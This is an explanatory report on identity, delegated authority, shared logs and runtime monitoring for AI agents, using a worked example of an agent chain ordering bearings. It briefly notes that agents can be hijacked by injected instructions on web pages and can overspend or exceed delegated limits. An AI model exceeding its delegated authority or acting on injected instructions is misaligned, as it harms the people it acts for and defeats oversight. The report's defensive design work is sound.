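# Agent identity, shared telemetry and runtime assurance in AI agent ecosystems

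## What changes when software agents act for people

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions on other systems. An agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft, and it may also book a flight, edit a database or pay an invoice. Companies and individuals now let agents act across many services, often through agents that belong to someone else, and it can be hard to establish afterwards which agent did something, for whom and with what permission. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed a remedy with four parts. Agents would have identities, and credentials would delegate a person's authority to them. Telemetry, the data that running software emits about its own activity, would take a form that different organisations can read. Runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system as it runs and intervening when needed, would keep agents within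 stated limits.

### Agents, scripts and service accounts

Software acted for people long before language models. A purchasing department might run a script, a fixed list of instructions, that orders more of an item whenever stock falls below a threshold. The script logs in to the ordering system through a service account, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. An administrator gives the account the few permissions the job requires in advance. If the script orders the wrong part, somebody reads the code and finds the line that caused the error.

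This works because the administrator knows the job beforehand. With an agent, the administrator often does not. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, contrasts the instructions given to agents with those given to ordinary applications. A click on a "buy" button is unambiguous and leaves a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent may instead receive a scanned invoice with a spoken command, or a long email thread with one line of instruction on top, and has to work out from these both the task and the limits of its authority. Its behaviour is also non-deterministic, meaning that the same request can lead to different steps, so reading the code is no longer enough to tell what the program will do.

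The agent also chooses its own means. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This raises the questions of whether the agent may use any platform, whether and how often it must report back, and whether it may hand parts of the work to others. Kolt notes that similar questions about human agents and their principals (the people or organisations on whose behalf they act) have long been studied in the common law of agency and the economics of delegation. He is less confident about the existing answers, because monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent reaches.

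An agent can also start or hire other agents, for example by calling copies of itself or by training or programming a new one for a narrow job. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) counted these sub-agents among the risks specific to agents, because each one can malfunction or be compromised by an attacker, and stopping the first agent may leave the others running. The paper also said that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

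For these reasons, a product name is not enough to identify an agent. The useful unit is the agent instance, which is one running copy of an agent, rather than the model or product it is built on. Two instances of the same product can have different users, tools and memories, and an attacker may have hijacked only one of them.

### An order for 400 bearings

Alice is a buyer at a manufacturer. Her order passes through four hops:

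1. Alice tells her assistant agent to reorder 400 bearings for at most €5,000.
2. The assistant starts a sub-agent and gives it the job of finding a supplier and agreeing a price.
3. The sub-agent deals with an agent that a supplier runs.
4. The supplier's agent calls a payment service, which moves the money.

Two open protocols standardise these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how an agent reaches tools and data, such as the manufacturer's stock database, and Agent2Agent (A2A) covers how one agent delegates a task to another and follows its progress.

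The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as open source in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium, about a year later (SiliconANGLE, *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements*, 2026). Before MCP, according to Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026), a model without tools could only list steps for the user to carry out by hand. In their July release post, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly.

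A2A is younger. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) announced that the foundation would host this protocol as well, and lists supply chains and financial services among the places where it already runs in production. The protocol is designed to treat the agent at the other end as opaque, as Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, and this matters a good deal for Alice. The sub-agent receives a public description of the supplier's agent, a task number and a series of states such as "working" or "completed". Neither the sub-agent nor anyone at the manufacturer who later tries to reconstruct the purchase receives any information about that agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

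The same computer security terms apply at every hop. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. A credential is what the party presents as proof, such as a password or a cryptographic key. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that a server issues so that a program can make requests without holding the user's password. It normally covers only certain actions. A log is a chronological record of events in a system. The relying party is the service or agent that must decide whether to accept another agent's request. At the third hop this is the supplier's agent, and at the fourth it is the payment service.

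When an agent calls a service, the service needs proof of which software is calling and proof that a real user delegated these particular permissions to it. Many deployments don't make this distinction. For example, an assistant logs in with Alice's own credentials, and every system it uses records its activity as hers. This is impersonation, and it leaves services unable to tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and limited authority, so a service can identify both the agent and the user it acts for. South found in 2025 that agents often still acted indistinguishably from their users, and urged that delegation replace impersonation.

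The delegation chain runs from the authorising human through every agent to the final action. The authorising human is the identifiable person whose decision gave an agent the authority it used. Here that person is Alice, although the money belongs to her employer. The chain also crosses trust domains, which are sets of systems whose identities a single organisation issues and controls. The first two hops stay inside the manufacturer's domain, the third enters the supplier's, and the fourth enters the payment service's. The supplier's agent requests the manufacturer's money, even though it acts for the supplier, whose interest in the price conflicts with Alice's.

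Suppose the manufacturer's account shows a payment of €6,200. Its finance department will want to know which agent acted, and whether an impostor with a stolen credential could have done so. It will also want to know for whom the agent acted and under what authority, including whether Alice's €5,000 limit reached the sub-agent or was lost at the second hop. Finally, it will want to know whether the agent accepted a higher price, bought more bearings or added express freight, and who could have stopped it. The questions of which agent acted, for whom and under what authority together make up attribution, which means establishing which agent acted, through which delegation chain, and which human authorised the action.

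### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

Efforts to make such questions answerable go back to "Visibility into AI Agents", a 2024 paper by twelve researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and other institutions. Chan and colleagues defined visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. They modelled this on how organisations already supervise delegated work, as when employers review staff or shareholders commission audits of managers. They assessed three measures for increasing visibility.

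An agent identifier indicates that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. It can be as simple as an extra line in the header of a request to a service. Its designer must choose which outputs carry it (perhaps only purchases, or only purchases above some sum), which parties can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent is present. The identifier can also link to further information in what the paper calls an agent card, such as the names of the user, the developer and the deployer (the company that runs the agent for its users). A2A later used the same name for something narrower, the public description that an agent posts about itself.

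Real-time monitoring examines activity as it happens so that a deployer or service can intervene. It does not require keeping a record. The paper compares it to a messaging app's filter, which deletes harmful content immediately whether or not the company stores the chats. Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as spending caps and lists of permitted tools, because the monitor has to produce a result immediately. For a large purchase, the deployer might pause the agent and verify the user's approval before letting it continue, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

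Activity logs help people investigate an agent's actions afterwards. Deployers and service providers would both keep them, since the deployer's log covers all of the agent's behaviour and the service provider's log covers the agent's effects on that provider's service.

Identifiers, monitoring and logs were meant to support one another. Identifiers let a monitor combine the activity of several agents and so detect a group colluding on prices, even when no single agent looks suspicious. Logs reveal unfamiliar behaviour, which engineers can then add to what the monitor looks for. The paper acknowledged that if agents come to do much of what people do, information about agents is very nearly information about people, and a government or a deployer could use it for surveillance. Users can also escape any measure that relies on deployers by running agents on private hardware. The paper presented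 a range of options for study and did not call for immediate adoption.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published the same year, develops the first of the three measures. It proposes identifying individual instances of an AI system rather than the product, because existing mechanisms are inadequate. An access token for one service does not carry over when an agent uses another. A user account combines the activity of all of one person's agents. A text field containing the system's name proves nothing, since an attacker can copy it. The proposed ID consists of a unique identifier and a set of attributes, which can include the IDs of the instances that created this one and of those it created.

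In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent starts several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers, and each places scam calls. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with the call record, so investigators can follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police could probably find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so IDs might only save time. It also concedes that a user can break a link by manually copying an old instance's inputs into a new one. Because a forged ID could lead to an accusation against an innocent user, the paper advises against treating IDs as sole or conclusive evidence. It recommends only limited experiments, chiefly where agents move money or contact people.

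Current practice has closed only part of this gap. Under the July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), every request carries the identity of the client, the application that makes the call. In the protocol's published example, this identity consists of an application name and a version number, which do not distinguish Alice's assistant from any other copy of the same application. An attacker can also imitate the name, so proof of identity has to come from the protocol's separate rules on authorisation.

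*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) deals with systems outside an agent that shape how it interacts with everyone else. Most research on safe agents tries to change the agent itself, for instance by training it to follow instructions. The paper compares changing the agent to training drivers, and building external systems to installing traffic lights. It assigns this infrastructure three functions: attribution, shaping interactions, and responding to harm.

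Under attribution, it adds identity binding, which authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions, as a number plate and a registry link a car to its driver. The identity need not be public, since an intermediary could hold it and disclose it only for something like a legal claim. Under interaction, it adds the oversight layer, a monitor with an interface for rejecting the agent's action or supplying missing information. Under response, it adds incident reports, as well as rollbacks, which undo what an agent has done. A rollback would let Alice's employer reverse the €6,200 payment, which none of the three measures in the visibility paper provides for.

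### How the parts depend on one another

If every agent in the order had a verified identity but nothing else were in place, the payment service could confirm that the €6,200 payment request came from the supplier's agent. It could not confirm that anyone at the manufacturer had agreed to the sum, because verifying an agent's identity does not show what it is permitted to do. Delegation grants that permission, but it also depends on identity. If a credential authorises buying €5,000 of bearings but is not tied to a particular agent, anyone who holds it can use it, including a thief.

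Telemetry is only as reliable as the identities recorded in it. If the assistant logged in as Alice, even a carefully kept log will record that Alice placed the order, and she cannot show otherwise. If the log names the agents but nobody recorded what each was allowed to do, the finance department can see that the sub-agent accepted €6,200 but cannot tell whether it exceeded its limit or never received one. Even perfect delegation records show only what the agents were permitted to do, not what they did.

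Run-time checks depend on identity, stated limits and records. A check can block a payment above €5,000 only if it receives the limit in machine-readable form, and it can suspend the right agent only if it can tell that agent from the others. It often needs the record of earlier actions too. If the sub-agent orders from two suppliers at €3,000 each, each payment is under the limit but together they exceed it, and only a check with access to the first can refuse the second. With records but no checks, Alice would learn of the overspending only after the money had gone. Records are still needed to find problems that checks miss. A supplier's agent that adds 2% to every invoice for a year may never trigger a check, and only someone who reviews the accumulated entries would notice the pattern.

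Dependence between organisations is the hardest to handle. Chan and colleagues point out in the infrastructure paper that tokens issued under OAuth, the common standard for letting one application act in another on a user's behalf, are specific to a single service. The tokens do not link an agent's activity with one counterparty to its activity with the next, or a sub-agent to the agent that created it. South, writing about standards, similarly concludes that today's frameworks work well within one trust domain while the user is present, but may fall short when agents cross domains or continue without the user.

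The parts also differ in how much they depend on other organisations. According to the infrastructure paper, an oversight layer is useful even if only one company adopts it, but an agent ID is of little use until others recognise it. Alice's employer can therefore name its own agents, cap their spending and log their work for the first two hops without asking anyone. For the third and fourth hops, the employer depends on which identities and limits the supplier and the payment service accept, and on what they choose to record.

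## How an agent is identified

Before the supplier can accept an identity issued by Alice's employer, the two companies need to agree on what it refers to. "Alice's purchasing assistant" could mean four things. The model is the trained network that generates the agent's output. The product is the application a vendor has built on that model. The deployment is the product as her employer has set it up, with its own instructions, tools and spending rules. The instance is the copy that was running when Alice placed her order. The sub-agent it started is a second instance and needs its own identity.

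A model identifier helps when a version turns out to be faulty, because every company that uses that version can then check its agents. But it can't distinguish the manufacturer's assistant from another company's if both use the same model. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, notes that two deployments of the same model share a model identity even when they behave differently. The review places most identity-related vulnerabilities at the deployment level. An attacker can insert new instructions into an agent's prompt or steal its credentials without changing the model.

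In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues define an instance as roughly one chat session, with one user and one interaction history. Their proposed identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. A fine-tuned version of a system gets a new system identifier, because further training can change its behaviour. A session that the user saves and later reloads keeps its ID, since earlier incidents are still relevant to it. Deployers can't assign an ID to every instance, because a user could run a program at home that merges the output of two hosted agents, and neither deployer would know that this third agent existed.

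Engineers who run servers usually identify the workload instead, which is a running process or container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run). One process may serve dozens of employees at once, so a workload identity could show which of the manufacturer's programs sent a request without showing whether it came from Alice's session or a colleague's. To attribute the €6,200 payment, the manufacturer would have to record both the workload and the session.

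### Giving a running program an identity

Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, the most mature option for authenticating agents. It is an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is the software that implements it. Programs have often proved their identity with a stored password or key, which anyone who finds it can copy. SPIRE removes the need for one. Going by the accounts in *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) and in Otsuka and colleagues, Alice's assistant would get its identity as follows:

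1. An administrator registers a name for the assistant, along with the properties a program must have to receive it, such as the user account it runs under or the fingerprint of its container image.
2. SPIRE runs a helper program on each host, the machine on which other programs run. The helper proves to a central SPIRE server which host it is on.
3. The assistant starts and requests an identity from the helper on its own host. It presents no password. The helper queries the operating system or the container platform to find out which program is calling.
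4. If the answers match the registered properties, the assistant receives an identity document, which is either a certificate of the kind websites use or a signed token. The document names the trust domain and the assistant within it.
5. The document expires quickly, and SPIRE replaces it automatically.
6. When the assistant connects to the stock database, each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This is mutual TLS, a two-way version of the check a browser makes on a website.

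Under SPIFFE, a rogue program on the same host as an AI assistant can't obtain the assistant's identity by requesting it, because the program's properties don't match the assistant's. A stolen identity document is useful only briefly. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a separate identity protocol for agents, lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among SPIFFE's production users. It concedes that, for fixed infrastructure, SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than its own design.

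Mutual TLS identifies only the two ends of one connection. If the assistant's request passes through a gateway, the database receives the gateway's certificate and no evidence of the assistant. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, is working on a fix in which the agent also signs each request. In the version that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the signature covers details such as the address and the time, so a thief who captures one request can't make another without the agent's private key. In April, Sheffer (2026) submitted a revised draft on signed requests between workloads.

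The method is much weaker at the third hop, where the sub-agent meets the supplier's agent. As South points out, SPIFFE certificates are reliable because the employer controls its own hosts and can inspect them. The supplier can't control or inspect those hosts. If the manufacturer shared the keys for verifying its certificates, the supplier could confirm that the manufacturer had issued one to the sub-agent, but it would still have to trust the manufacturer about which program was running. *AIP* also notes that a SPIFFE identity used for an MCP tool call has no defined link to the card that an agent publishes under A2A, so a service can't match the two.

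Recent processors from Intel, AMD and Arm offer a partial way round this. They can isolate a whole virtual machine and supply evidence about it, which a verifier checks on behalf of the relying party in a process known as attestation. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a credential proves the agent's identity, while attestation proves the integrity of what the agent runs on. The supplier could then rely on the chip maker instead of the manufacturer's IT department. But the paper argues that verified hardware isn't enough to govern agents and that their capabilities should be attested too. The hardware check will also still succeed if a malicious web page hijacks the sub-agent's prompt with false instructions, because the program itself hasn't changed.

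### Four models for agent identity

South sets out four ways to organise agent identities, which differ mainly in who vouches for the agent.

| Model | Source of the identity | Where it would fit in Alice's order |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced service account | The employer issues a workload identity and adds the agent's model, provider and version | The assistant reads the stock database |
| Delegated user sub-identity | The identity derives from Alice's login session but remains distinct from hers | The assistant places an order for Alice |
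| Federated trust | Each company issues its own identities and accepts the other's under a common framework | The supplier's agent checks the sub-agent |
| Portable identity | The agent has a globally unique identifier and holds its own keys | The sub-agent approaches a supplier the manufacturer has never dealt with |

South expects companies to adopt the enhanced service account first, because it extends something they already use. The delegated sub-identity relies on "on-behalf-of" tokens, which name both the user and the agent. This works poorly when one assistant serves the whole purchasing department, because there is no single session to derive the identity from. South found no popular protocol for agents that several people share. Federation lets each company keep its own identity provider, provided the companies have agreed whose identities they accept.

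A portable identity requires no such agreement beforehand. It can use decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a World Wide Web Consortium standard in which the holder of an identifier controls its keys. The agent would also carry verifiable credentials, which are signed statements from other parties. For example, the manufacturer might sign a credential confirming that the agent buys on its behalf, and the supplier could check the signature without contacting a central provider.

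However, a self-held key shows only that the same keyholder has returned. The credential has to establish who the keyholder is, so the supplier must trust the credential's issuer instead of an identity provider. Agents are also easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues note that two copies of an agent are cryptographically indistinguishable unless the agent's key is tied to particular hardware. One proposal they cite puts a fingerprint of the model's parameters and software version into the DID record, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would expose a substituted model but not a hijacked prompt.

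### Client registration in MCP

Before an application can use an OAuth server, its developer normally has to register it with that server and receive a client ID. This was impractical for MCP, in which any application should be able to connect to any server, because developers would have had to register with every server separately. MCP instead used dynamic client registration, in which an application registers itself through a public address and immediately receives an ID.

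South calls this a critical security flaw because registration required no link to a developer or any other accountable party. Suppose the supplier runs an MCP server and finds that one client has submitted 500 false orders. The supplier's records contain an ID that its own server generated and whatever name the application supplied. Blocking the ID achieves little because the application can register again a second later. An attacker can also overload the server by registering repeatedly.

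With hosted client metadata, the developer publishes a document about the application at a secure web address, which serves as the client ID. The server fetches and checks the document when the client connects, so nobody has to register beforehand. The ID leads to a domain and whoever controls it. Anyone can buy a domain, so this doesn't make a client trustworthy, but it gives the supplier someone to contact and a name that can acquire a reputation. South, writing in October 2025 when this was still a proposal for MCP, judged it insufficient as an identity for an agent because every copy of the same desktop application could give the same address.

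### Owners, transfers and removal

Someone must also remain responsible for each identity. The Non-Human Identity Management Group, an industry body that Otsuka and colleagues cite, recommends a central registry that records an owner for every identity a company issues. Companies already manage employees' accounts in a similar way through SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management. When the personnel system records that someone has joined, changed jobs or left, SCIM updates that person's access to other systems. A proposed extension adds a record type for agents, with attributes, owners and group memberships. The manufacturer could then manage the assistant through the same process. South describes this work as experimental. The extension covers creating and removing accounts and, as *AIP* notes, does not control what an agent may do at run time.

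The registry has to be updated when the agent changes. If the vendor replaces the model behind the assistant, the assistant may behave differently under the same name, which is why South wants the identity to include the model and version. Such details easily go out of date. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

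Suppose Alice leaves the company. If the assistant's identity depends on her account, closing the account may interrupt orders halfway, and leaving it open keeps an agent active that no current employee is responsible for. South recommends treating the transfer of ownership as a standard event, separate from any one user's workflow. Because the new owner did not authorise the orders that Alice placed, the registry should record when ownership changed as well as who the current owner is.

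Revoking an agent's credentials may leave its registration and its relationships with other systems in place, and a compromised agent could use them to return. Removing the agent deletes the identity itself. The central provider then notifies connected systems, which take the agent off their access lists and transfer or close any resources it owned. South wants all of the agent's entitlements permanently deleted at removal. However, an investigator may need to know months later which agent an old ID referred to, and Chan and colleagues point out that banks must keep comparable records for set periods. The manufacturer should therefore delete the agent's permissions but keep its history. It also can't assume that removal takes effect everywhere, because a supplier that misses the notification may keep accepting the agent until its credential expires.

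### Agents that browse the web

Some agents bypass all of these arrangements by operating web pages directly, clicking and typing as a person would. This makes it very hard for a website to tell the agent from its user. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, argues that its assistant works just like a human assistant when it fetches a page for someone. Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, recounts both positions.

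Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by the user-agent string, text in which a browser or bot names itself, or by lists of network addresses. Anyone can copy the text, and address lists are hard to interpret when agents run on rented cloud servers. Web Bot Auth, a protocol in development at the IETF, replaces both with signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains how it works. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes that web address. The website fetches the key, checks the signature, and can then allow, slow down or block all traffic associated with the web address. To change keys, the operator publishes the new key beside the old one and withdraws the old one later, so websites still recognise the agent.

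A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at the address signed the message. According to the draft, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. If Alice's assistant ordered through the supplier's website, the signature might identify the company that hosts the assistant, but not Alice or her employer. An operator can also abandon an address with a bad record and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

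The main objection is that signatures could close off parts of the web. South foresees two tiers, in which identified agents get full access and anonymous ones are restricted. Much of the criticism focuses on Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites and employs one of the draft's two authors. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, agrees that signed requests are the right long-term method but objects to a design that makes Cloudflare the arbiter and point of entry. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, raises a similar concern about the company's plan for an index of agents it has verified and approved.

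Cloudflare has proposed a registry format, a list of addresses where websites can find agents' keys. Anyone could write such a list, and websites could choose whose lists to import. Akamai, a competitor that also verifies signatures, lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a verified bot. The IETF draft does not specify how websites should treat unsigned requests. Chan and colleagues would let agents without IDs keep their access, perhaps at a lower rate.

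These replies show that the protocol doesn't require a gatekeeper, but one could still emerge. A small shop that pays a company to filter its traffic will probably keep the default settings, and if most shops do the same, the default list will determine which agents can use those shops. An open format would help most if websites imported lists from several sources, but neither company offers evidence that they do.

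### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer and colleagues provide the most careful figures. Of the 30 agents they studied, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent documented that it signed its requests. Seven published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that websites could check, while six used strings resembling Chrome's, which made their traffic look like a person's. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was AI.

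The Index covers prominent, general-purpose products and is not a random sample. It is based on public information up to the end of 2025, not on tests of the agents. All the developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four made substantive comments, so some agents may have signed their requests without their developers saying so publicly. The figure of one in 30 may also be out of date. CHEQ, which sells bot protection, reports that Shopify announced signing in May 2026 and that Google began signing its bots' requests in June, but this does not show what share of agents now sign.

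The evidence on agent identity inside companies is weaker. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and that 45.6% run them on shared keys, but they give neither the sample size nor the sponsor alongside these numbers. They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 non-human identities for every human one. That ratio covers non-human identities of every kind, so it does not show how many belong to AI agents.

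### What an ID reveals about the user

An identifier precise enough to trace a payment can also be used to track a customer. If the sub-agent presents the same ID every month, the supplier can learn how often the manufacturer runs short of bearings and the highest price it has accepted, and can set its next offer accordingly.

Chan and colleagues compare tracking through agent IDs to tracking through cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people across websites. Even if an ID reveals nothing about the agent's user, the times and details of the agent's activity can. The deployer may also keep a database that links IDs to user accounts, which an attacker could steal or a government could demand. A business that recognises a particular person's agent can try to influence it, for example by feeding it text that favours the business's products. Political campaigns could do the same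 to affect how people vote.

IDs could also lead to unfair exclusion. A service might assign a risk score to users whose agents resemble those involved in fraud, and people could lose access because of a misleading correlation. If people refuse an ID to avoid these risks, other agents might stop dealing with their agents.

One technical remedy is to reveal less. In February, Pauly (2026) asked an IETF working group whether to adopt a draft that would let an agent sign with a pseudonymous key that names nobody. This protects the user only if the agent uses a different key on each website, because a single key used everywhere can be tracked as easily as a name. South points to anonymous credentials, with which an agent could prove that it has permission to buy without disclosing which agent it is, but considers integrating them with existing standards a significant challenge. Changing IDs often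 would also make an agent harder to trace after an incident, unless someone such as Alice's employer kept a private record of which IDs belonged to the same agent.

### Extending existing systems or starting again

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agent identity needs a new design from first principles. Human identity systems assume a person who persists over time and can't be copied. An agent can run as thousands of copies, may remember nothing between tasks and can respond differently to the same input. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) argues that each existing technology was built for something other than agents: certificates for hosts and people, OAuth for applications, and SPIFFE for workloads. It adds that no popular framework for building agents provides an identity that another organisation can verify.

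South prefers to extend standards such as OAuth and SCIM, partly because developers would have to integrate with each proprietary system separately, and each system would have its own vulnerabilities. An IETF draft called AIMS takes this approach by combining OAuth with SPIFFE and the related work on signed requests. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already runs such a combination in production.

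The differences between agents and humans are a weak argument for designing a new identity system. Agents are short-lived and easy to copy, but so is the software SPIFFE was designed for, which starts, stops and multiplies automatically. In their own review of standards, Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and its companion work at the IETF as the only option ready for production use. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* argues that no design yet combines the existing building blocks, which is a reason to combine them rather than replace them.

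The unpredictability of agents is a better argument for a new identity design. Otsuka and colleagues stress that a valid certificate shows which program is connecting but not what it will do next. An employee's badge has the same limit, which employers handle through permissions and supervision. But Otsuka and colleagues define identity more broadly, as the relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do. By that definition, a certificate can never be enough, and the new design they call for would have to include continuous monitoring. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much the word "identity" should cover.

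The evidence favours extension for establishing which program is calling within one company, but the case is unproven between companies. The security section of AIMS still read "TODO Security" when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it, and Block's deployment is a single example. *AIP* notes that another IETF draft, which ties an agent's identity to its owner's, works between two parties but not along a longer chain such as the one in Alice's order.

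## How a person's authority is passed to an agent and onwards

A workload identity lets the manufacturer's order system identify Alice's assistant, but the system still needs evidence that Alice asked for the bearings. The assistant can either impersonate her or act as her delegate, and the order system receives different information in each case.

Under impersonation, the assistant presents a token that identifies only Alice. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the IETF standard for trading one token for another, notes that the rights in such a token can still be narrow. The token may allow only orders, expire after ten minutes or work only once. But the order system can't block the assistant without also blocking Alice.

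Under delegation, the token identifies both Alice and the assistant, so the order system can set different rules for each. It might let the assistant place orders but not change a supplier's bank details, although Alice can do both.

### A token for Alice's order

Standard OAuth lets a user grant access to an application, but it has no step in which the user agrees to a particular agent. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed adding one. Applied to Alice's order, their flow runs as follows:

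1. The assistant notifies the purchasing application that it needs to act for Alice, and supplies its own identifier.
2. The application tries to place the order. The order system refuses because the request has no valid token, or has one that doesn't cover orders.
3. The application sends Alice's browser to the manufacturer's authorisation server, which issues tokens. The request lists the permissions it wants and identifies the assistant in a new field called "requested_actor".
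4. Alice logs in and agrees. The server returns a short-lived, single-use code, which it has linked to Alice, the application and the assistant.
5. The application sends back the code with a one-time secret, which shows that it is the application that began the process, and an "actor token", which authenticates the assistant.
6. The server checks that the assistant in the actor token is the agent Alice agreed to. If so, it issues an access token.
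7. The application places the order again with the new token.

The access token might contain the following, with invented names and addresses:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-assistant-17" }
}
```

"iss" is the server that issued the token, and "aud" is the only service that should accept it. "sub", the subject, is Alice. "act", the actor, is the assistant. "scope" lists what the token permits. "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026. The server signs the token, so the order system can detect any change to it.

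The signature proves that the server issued the token, but not that Alice saw a request. Senarath and Dissanayaka describe their method as requiring explicit consent, but their detailed rules allow, rather than require, the server to display a consent screen. Even a recorded click would not show what Alice understood. Their draft expired in February 2026 without adoption by an IETF working group. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), a draft from August, covers much of the same ground using existing token fields. The "act" field comes from the token exchange standard, so it doesn't depend on either draft.

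### Adding the sub-agent

The assistant now starts a sub-agent to find a supplier. If it simply handed over its own token, the sub-agent's requests would appear to come from the assistant. Instead, the sub-agent can ask the authorisation server for an exchange. It presents the token that carries Alice's authority and a second token that proves its own identity. The server issues a new token, in which Alice is still the subject and the actor field has two layers:

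```json
"sub": "alice",
"act": {
  "sub": "sourcing-agent-42",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-assistant-17" }
}
```

The outer entry identifies the sub-agent, which is the current actor, and the inner entry identifies the assistant that acted before it. If the sub-agent left out its own token, the server could not express delegation, and the result would be impersonation. The server should also authenticate whoever requests the exchange. Otherwise, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

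Under the standard, a service deciding whether to grant access must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, such as the one in the inner entry, are "informational only". Suppose the manufacturer's security team discovers that an attacker has hijacked purchasing-assistant-17. The order system can read that identifier in the sub-agent's token, but the standard does not allow it to refuse the order on that ground. Someone has to revoke or refuse the token at the authorisation server instead.

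For an investigator, the nested entries show which path the authorisation server recorded. They are good evidence if the server is trustworthy, but neither agent signs its own entry. They also do not record the limits at each step, because an actor entry contains only identity information. The token has a single scope, which applies to the current actor, so an investigator could not tell from it whether the assistant's own limit had been €5,000 or €50,000.

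The path may also be incomplete. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a path across several exchanges, so one company's server might keep the assistant's entry and the next might drop it. The standard also doesn't specify whether an agent that exchanges tokens twice should appear twice.

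Alice's original token can include an optional field, "may_act", that identifies who may act for her, so the server can check a delegation before it happens. Without such a check, a server that validated the two tokens separately could give Alice's authority to an agent she had never dealt with. The field suits a long-lived assistant better than a sub-agent, which may not exist when the server issues Alice's token.

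Three proposals address these gaps. Prasad and colleagues define six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one structure for the actor field across several kinds of token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines existing OAuth extensions to cover evidence of consent and delegation over several hops. All three are individual drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF, so a supplier can't yet assume that its customers' tokens follow any of them.

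### Limits that can only shrink

Attenuation means that no agent in a chain has more authority than the party before it. Let A₀ be the set of actions that Alice may take, A₁ the set her assistant may take, A₂ the set the sub-agent may take, and so on. The rule is:

Aₙ ⊆ Aₙ₋₁ for every hop n ≥ 1

An agent at hop n may take only actions that the party at hop n−1 was already allowed to take, so no agent in the chain can have authority that Alice lacked.

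Suppose Alice may order any part for up to €20,000. For this task, A₁ contains only orders for up to 400 bearings, costing no more than €5,000 in total. The assistant may lower the sub-agent's limit to €4,500 or restrict it to three approved suppliers, since either change removes actions from the set. It may not raise the limit or add a different part. An order for €6,200 lies outside A₁, so no agent further along can have the authority to place it.

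An authorisation server can guarantee this by granting only the overlap between what the assistant has and what it asks to pass on. If the assistant requests the set G₂ for the sub-agent, the server grants A₂ = A₁ ∩ G₂. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity and payments company ChainIT, also treats effective authority as the intersection of all the limits that apply. The token exchange standard (Jones and colleagues) doesn't require this intersection rule. It recommends restricting the scope and lifetime of tokens, but leaves the decision to each server's policy.

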